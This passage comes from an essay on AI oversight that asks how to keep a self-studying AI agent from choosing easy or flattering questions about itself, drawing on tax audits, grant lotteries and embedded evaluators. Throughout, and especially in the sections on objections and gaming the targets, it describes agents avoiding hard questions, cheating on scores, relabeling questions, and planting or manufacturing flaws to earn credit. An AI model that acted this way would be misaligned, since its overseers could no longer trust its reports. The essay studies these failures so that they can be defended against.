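The estimate of severity is worse. The true average is 0.336 points per question, but the corrected estimate will be about 0.04, 0.54 or 1.04, depending on whether the two hard questions reveal zero, one or two flaws. Nearly half of the time they reveal none, and the overseer would conclude that the system is about a ninth as bad as it is.

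If the agent chose no hard questions, the overseer would have no results from them to reweight. The overseer could conclude only that the flaw rate is between 3.6%, if no hard question would reveal a flaw, and 13.6%, if they all would.

The agent's selection probabilities are also unknown. The overseer could estimate them by asking for 200 fresh agendas and counting how often each question appears, but a question that never appears might still have a selection probability of up to 1.5%, above the pool's average of 1%. The estimates would be fairly reliable for whole strata, but weighting by stratum can't correct for an agent that picks the mildest of the hard questions.

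Reweighting works much better with a few random questions of the kinds the agent rarely chose. If investigators answer 50 randomly chosen hard questions and use them in place of the agent's two, the standard error of the estimate falls from 3.7 percentage points to 1.9. This still assumes that the agent's easy questions are typical of easy questions.

### The nearest existing comparison

Researchers have compared the methods that AI agents and people choose for fixing known flaws. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) themselves picked the benchmarks and the ten failures, which included deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then invented ways to train small models out of each failure and received a score after every attempt.

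The team also asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field, to each spend up to eight hours developing a method for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

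That comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after each score, while the people submitted one idea and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

In a fairer test, 30 new agent runs started from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 the agent chose its own starting point. Both groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. All the agents had read the same literature survey, so the ones without a human idea still had plenty of human ideas to draw on.

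This seems to conflict with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which assigned directions helped. The difference may be due to the shared survey or to chance.

The agents in the newer study also mostly used one type of method for each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Their scores kept improving anyway, but an agent that chooses questions about itself gets no such scores.

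In the part of the study closest to self-study, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall, because they measured only those ten failures. If the released model has an unlisted eleventh failure, neither score would reflect it. They also warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve.

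The study first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the evidence better because the study shows that agents can be good at solving problems that people have already identified and measured.

Agents and people may disagree more about what to measure than about other research decisions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scores how well agents reconstruct the ideas behind human research. The agents scored 0.49 on empirical analysis, 0.32 on new methods and only 0.18 on benchmarks and evaluation. A self-study agenda is mostly evaluation, so an agent's could differ a lot from a human's. A low score doesn't show whose choice was better. To find that out, the overseer would need to investigate both agendas.

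In Fujimura's five final runs, agents chose their own questions, but there were no comparison runs with human-set or random questions. A second model criticised each agent's top five candidates, but this never changed the agent's choice. Four of the five chosen questions used the same recent kind of satellite data, although the agents could not see one another's runs. None of the 77 candidates concerned AI, probably because the agents were instructed to look at societal problems. In an earlier run, where the instructions named future research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 chose to study whether AI agents check their work less when the results support their hypothesis. Instructions can evidently lead an agent to choose an unflattering question about systems like itself.

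### What random audits have shown

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) combines random audits with targeted ones. By the early 2000s, it had not studied compliance in detail since the late 1980s, according to *Tax Administration*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS therefore started the National Research Program and chose about 46,000 tax returns at random.

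Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* reports that the vast majority of taxpayers paid accurately and on time, but that the country still lost more than $300 billion a year before counting enforcement and late payments. Audits of suspicious returns couldn't have established either fact, because most of those returns may well contain errors and the audits give no information about the returns nobody suspected.

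Random audits also improve the targeted ones. *Closing the gap* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007) describes this as their real value, because they show which kinds of taxpayers the IRS should audit. IRS estimates attributed $197 billion of the tax gap to individuals who underreported their income, and more than half of that to business income. A random arm could likewise show which strata deserve more of an agent's next agenda.

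Brazil used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for corruption. The data in IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the lottery picked some places more than once. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, researchers used these repeat audits to compare places audited before with places undergoing their first audit, and found less corruption in those audited before. If officials had instead targeted places they suspected of corruption, the comparison could easily have shown the opposite, because the most corrupt places would have been audited most often.

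If an agent returns only to topics where it has found flaws, the topics it has studied most will look worst, which makes it hard for an overseer to tell whether investigating a problem leads to improvement. Choosing repeat questions at random avoids this.

#### Keeping the draw honest

People need to be able to check that a random draw was random. In July 2022, a media outlet reported that the IRS might not have chosen certain taxpayers for its research audits at random. The head of the IRS and members of Congress asked for an investigation, and TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency, published *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) in response. Brazil held its lotteries in public. An AI company could fix the pool of questions, let an outsider supply the random seed, and publish both so that anyone could repeat the draw.

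A random arm can also gradually stop being random. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a more recent review, finds that the IRS now uses AI models to select returns for the National Research Program, without controls that fully match key accountability practices. There may be good statistical reasons to use such models, but if an agent helps choose the random questions about itself, the overseer can no longer treat them as an independent check.

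Random selection also doesn't help when auditors miss problems. *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* notes that estimates from an earlier programme of random audits needed a substantial correction for noncompliance that auditors hadn't detected. The overseer could use the planted flaws in the experiment to make a similar correction.

### Objections

#### Human pools are biased too

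If everyone who wrote questions for the pool overlooks something, the agent, the panel and the random draw will all miss it. The experiment tests how well the agent chooses from the pool, but it is a much weaker test of whether the pool is complete.

Using different kinds of question authors should help. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares human experts and AI models that checked benchmarks for errors, and describes complementary blind spots. In one task, the official solution left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models caught this, and the experts missed it. In another, the experts added a formatting rule that the task arguably didn't need.

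That comparison also shows why the human agenda shouldn't serve as an answer key. It scored the models by their agreement with the experts, so the models got no credit for finding errors the experts had missed. Station's scoring against published papers had the same drawback. In the three-arm experiment, the panel's questions count only if they lead to the discovery of flaws.

The agent's unaided agenda is also a check on the pool. If 30 of its 100 questions match nothing in the pool, the pool has gaps. Investigators can answer those 30 in a separate group, and the overseer can add them to the next pool. If all 100 match, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned from the same literature as the people who wrote the pool.

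Authors can also distort a pool by writing many versions of one question. A simple random draw would then favour that topic, so the overseer should fix each stratum's share of the sample before drawing.

#### Random questions waste effort

A simple random draw from this pool takes 90 of its 100 questions from the easy stratum, where flaws are rare. But a draw can still be random if it samples some strata more heavily than others. The IRS, for example, included extra high-income returns in its sample so that it could draw valid conclusions about smaller groups of taxpayers.

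Suppose the overseer randomly draws 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Investigators would expect to find 17 flaws instead of 6.6. Reweighting is straightforward because the overseer set the selection probabilities, and the standard error of the estimated flaw rate for the pool rises only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.6 percentage points. The estimate of average severity becomes about two and a half times as precise.

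Random audits also burden people in a way that random questions about an AI system don't. LAist's *Random Tax Audits Return to the IRS* describes 13,000 taxpayers facing audits, many of them unusually thorough, although the IRS had no reason to suspect them. A random question about an AI system mostly takes computing time and graders' attention. That could still be too much for a small company, which might begin with only the comparison of agendas.

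#### The agent may know it is being compared

An agent may choose its questions more carefully than usual if it expects them to be compared with human-set and randomized ones. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, so hiding the comparison may not work for long.

A better approach is to take agendas from the agent's ordinary work. The overseer could tell the agent that one agenda in ten will be used in a comparison, and choose which one at random only after the agent has committed to its questions. The agent then has no reason to treat any particular agenda differently, and the overseer doesn't have to deceive it. If the possibility of a comparison improves every agenda, the overseer benefits.

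The overseer could also measure the effect directly by announcing some comparisons in advance. Suppose the agent includes 10 hard questions in an agenda of 100 when the comparison is announced, and only 2 when it isn't. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The announced agenda would also show that the agent can recognise the hard questions as worth asking, so a blind spot would be an unlikely explanation for leaving them out of the other agenda.

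Investigators might also behave differently, especially if they are copies of the agent and recognise their own style of question. Rewriting every question in one format makes the style harder to recognise, and using investigators from another model family helps even more. The overseer should also log every test the investigators run. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. An investigator could likewise repeat a test of itself until the flaw failed to appear.

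## Changing how questions are assigned

If an agent rarely asks hard questions, the overseer could tell it to ask more of them. That may counter learned avoidance, but the agent still picks the questions. Other remedies leave part of the choice to chance or to someone else, or change what the agent gains from its choices. No one seems to have tested these remedies on an agent that studies itself, so the evidence comes from research funding, regulation and outside reviews of AI companies.

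### Random draws and quotas

An overseer can reserve a fixed share of every agenda for questions drawn at random from the pool. The agent doesn't choose these questions, so the draw can include ones it would have left out, whether from a preference for easy questions, avoidance or habit.

Suppose the agent can investigate 100 questions from the pool of 10,000, and the overseer reserves 20 places for a random draw. The draw will include 2 hard questions on average, with a 12% chance of including none. If the agent fills the other 80 places in its usual proportions, the agenda will have an average of 3.6 hard questions, compared with 2 if the agent had chosen all 100.

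With a quota, the overseer instead requires at least 20 questions from the hard stratum. At a flaw rate of 30%, these should reveal 6 flaws, more than the agent's whole agenda would have revealed without the quota. The table assumes that the overseer draws the quota questions at random from the hard stratum and that the agent chooses easy questions for the other 80.

| Agenda of 100 questions | Hard questions | Expected flaws | Expected severity points |
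|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses all 100 | 2 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 20 random, 80 chosen by the agent | 3.6 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Quota of 20 hard questions | 20 | 9.2 | 63.2 |

The quota also takes more time. If a hard question takes ten times as long as an easy one, the agenda with the quota takes more than twice as long as the agent's own, while the random share adds only about 12%. But the random share wastes effort if the agent is already good at choosing. If an agent would find 20 flaws with 100 questions of its own, replacing 20 of those questions with random ones makes it miss about 4 of those flaws and find 1.3 others.

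The random share mainly gives the overseer a trustworthy estimate of the pool's flaw rate, but the estimate takes several agendas to become precise. One agenda's 20 random questions give a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. After ten agendas there are 200 random questions, and the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

Neither method guarantees that the agent will investigate an assigned question properly. In the UK AISI tests, models working alone often marked safety tasks as complete before attempting them. It would be safer to give the assigned questions to a different investigator, or at least to check the agent's work on a few of them.

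#### When to trust the strata

A quota works better than choosing questions at random when the overseer knows where the serious flaws are likely to be, as in the table, but worse when the strata are badly drawn.

Suppose the overseer sorts the pool by subject into ten strata of 1,000 questions and requires two from each. But the serious flaws have little to do with subject. The questions that would reveal them are the 500 about tasks that last a day or more, which are spread evenly across the strata. An agent that prefers quick tests can meet every quota without asking any of the 500. Twenty questions drawn at random from the whole pool have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and five draws of twenty have a 99% chance.

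The quota would do just as well here if the overseer drew the two questions in each stratum at random, so much of the danger comes from letting the agent choose them. But even with random draws, a quota of 20 questions about cyberattacks won't find flaws that concern flattery, while a small random share of questions still reaches every stratum. Using both seems sensible, with most of the reserved places going to the quota.

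#### Lotteries for research grants

Some research funders already use chance to help decide which projects to support. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research.

Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues surveyed applicants to that scheme in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

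The survey shows that researchers will accept some randomness, especially after screening, but not that the lottery led to better research. A grant lottery also draws only from proposals that somebody wanted to write, so a scientist who avoids a risky topic never enters it. An overseer, however, can add unwelcome questions to a pool without the agent's agreement.

#### Minimums in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes something like a quota. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four main risks for every model the code covers, and to follow a structured process for identifying other large-scale risks. Fixing the four risks prevents a company from leaving out a whole category, but the code doesn't set a number of questions for each, and the company itself searches for further risks.

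The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable.

### Question-setters from other model families

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated noticeably different questions about the same model, so an overseer could use models from several families to generate questions about the agent. This should help most with blind spots and favourite topics, which copies of one model share. It should do less to reduce drift toward easy questions, since any model may tend to choose tests with clear scores.

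The benefit can disappear when someone combines the lists. If four models write 100 questions each and the agent picks the best 100, the agent is again choosing what to investigate, just from a longer list. The overseer could instead give each model 25 of the 100 places and let the models take turns picking questions, skipping near-duplicates, with no vetoes.

Writing the questions takes little effort. Secrecy may be the greater difficulty, because a company is unlikely to show a competitor's model the training records that would help it ask a pointed question. Models from different families have also learned from much of the same text, so they may all omit the same things. The overseer can check for this by recording which flaws only one model's questions revealed. If a model's questions reveal no such flaws over many agendas, it might be better to give its places to a person.

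### Outside evaluators

Another remedy is to let a separate party choose the questions. Outsiders who don't depend on the agent's developer have less reason to avoid unflattering questions or to judge the agent kindly. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence warned that evaluations can be biased when companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

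Outside evaluators have often had more freedom to choose their methods than to choose what they investigate. OpenAI, for example, describes its earlier work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which outside teams used their own methods to assess a particular capability.

#### The September commitments

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to having *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei wants the evaluators to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

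*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges the selection problem in his essay, writing that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The job he describes leaves open who chooses the questions, and much of it is checking the company's own statements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for scheming, also proposes designing evaluations to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A specific claim is easier to test than a vague worry, and a company can't easily avoid a test of something it has asserted. But if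 the company never claims that its model admits mistakes, an evaluator who works through the company's claims may never check whether it does.

#### Who set the scope

In the arrangements that followed, the company has usually set or approved the subject, and the evaluator has had more freedom within it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels conduct narrow investigations and need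 approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

METR has also published separate reviews of that report's sections on misalignment and automated research. For the February edition, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from METR about specific parts of the report. Such questions can expose a weak argument, but they are less likely to reveal that the report needed another section.

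OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four assessors. According to the company's text, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed. METR will "independently set assessment priorities", but only within that run and the agreed access. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.

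The third assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. They will judge the scope of the evaluations as well as their quality, which is close to reviewing an agenda. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. The fourth assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

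#### How this remedy fails

An evaluator with a narrow scope may choose questions well and still have little effect on coverage. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's scope will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote and Transluce's published terms support much of the criticism.

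Outsiders may also not know enough to ask the right question. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She criticises OpenAI for restricting interviews and withholding its internal Slack messages. Claude Mythos Preview had access to such messages when it noticed that Anthropic had no evaluation for training-gaming. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

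Evaluators' financial ties to the laboratories are another weakness. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI except for computing and equipment costs.

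An outside evaluator may also hand the choice of questions back to AI systems. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, and Mother Jones reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. If the agents also decide which records to examine closely, and they come from the model family under study, the evaluation may have the gaps it was supposed to fill.

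A minimum scope would limit the company's discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and model alignment. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. This minimum scope works like a quota, and it could leave out a fourth area that matters. An overseer could also let the evaluator alone choose a few additional questions in each assessment, which the company could refuse only for a stated security reason. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover embedded evaluators, and a law could include such a rule.

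### A record of declined questions

An agent or an evaluator can also publish the questions it considered but didn't investigate, with the reasons. This mainly counters avoidance. An agent that skipped questions about concealment every week would have to keep explaining why, and readers could compare the explanations.

There are partial precedents. METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test its open-weight gpt-oss models for dangerous capabilities and made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted nine and gave it reasons for declining the others. One recommendation was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about biology protocols, and OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research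 will list the questions it couldn't assess.

Keeping such a record takes little effort, but publishing it could show attackers which weaknesses are untested, so some entries may have to go to a regulator or a board committee instead. The record can also become a formality in which every entry reads "too expensive". And it can't contain questions that nobody considered.

An overseer can test the agent's reasons for declining questions by investigating a random sample of those questions. Suppose a sample of 20 reveals six flaws, while the questions the agent chose reveal about one flaw per 22. Then the agent has been declining questions that are more likely to expose flaws than the ones it chose. It may still have had good reasons, since the declined questions could have taken far more resources to answer, but the overseer can now estimate how many flaws were missed by skipping them.

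### Credit for finding flaws

None of the remedies so far change the agent's incentives. If training has taught an agent that reassuring reports please people, the overseer could reward it for finding flaws instead. Software companies do something similar with *bug bounties*, payments to outsiders who report security flaws. Freedom to Tinker reported in 2024 that general-purpose AI still lacked comparable incentives for outside evaluation.

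People whose task is to break a system seem to find problems. According to METR's list of publications, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The exercise had no comparison team with a neutral brief, so it doesn't show how much the instruction to attack contributed to these discoveries.

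Giving an agent credit for each flaw it finds is easy to introduce, but it leads the agent to choose questions likely to reveal flaws, so the overseer will still need random questions to estimate the flaw rate across the pool. It also encourages the agent to collect minor flaws. Weighting credit by severity helps, as long as someone other than the agent rates the severity.

### Gaming the targets

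An agent can meet any of these targets without improving its agenda, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If training rewards full coverage, the agent will learn the easiest way to achieve it.

The easiest way to fill an empty cell is with a trivial question. For example, an agent that needs an entry under "evading human oversight" could ask whether the system can define oversight. To catch this, the overseer can pair each of the agent's questions with a random one from the same stratum and ask graders which is the more demanding test, without telling them which one the agent chose. If the agent picked its questions at random, graders should rate its question as less demanding about half the time. The chance of this happening in all of ten comparisons would be about 1 in 1,000.

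An agent can also meet a quota by relabeling questions it already prefers. It might call a trivia test a test of honesty, much as exam questions about ethical theory passed for tests of misalignment in the benchmark study. To catch this, the overseer can remove the labels and have people who don't know the quotas sort the questions again. If the quota for concealment is 20 and the sorters put only five of the agent's 20 questions there, the agent is 15 short. The overseer should also fix the strata in advance so that the agent can't add one that is easy to fill.

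An agent that gets credit for finding flaws may manufacture them. Suppose a system hides a mistake once in 200 tries. An agent that repeats the test 500 times has a 92% chance of seeing this at least once, and it could then truthfully report that the system hides its mistakes without mentioning how often. An agent could also write a prompt so contrived that almost any system would fail. A second investigator should therefore repeat the test on a fresh copy, using a number of trials set beforehand, and report the failure rate. Someone should also judge whether the situation could plausibly arise in use.

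An agent that helps to build its successor could also leave a flaw in the new system and get credit for finding it later. The overseer could refuse credit for flaws in the agent's own work, but then the agent would have less reason to report its honest mistakes. A better rule may be to give some credit for reporting such a flaw, but always less than the agent would have earned by avoiding it. The version history of the code and training data can show where the flaw came from, if the agent can't edit that history.
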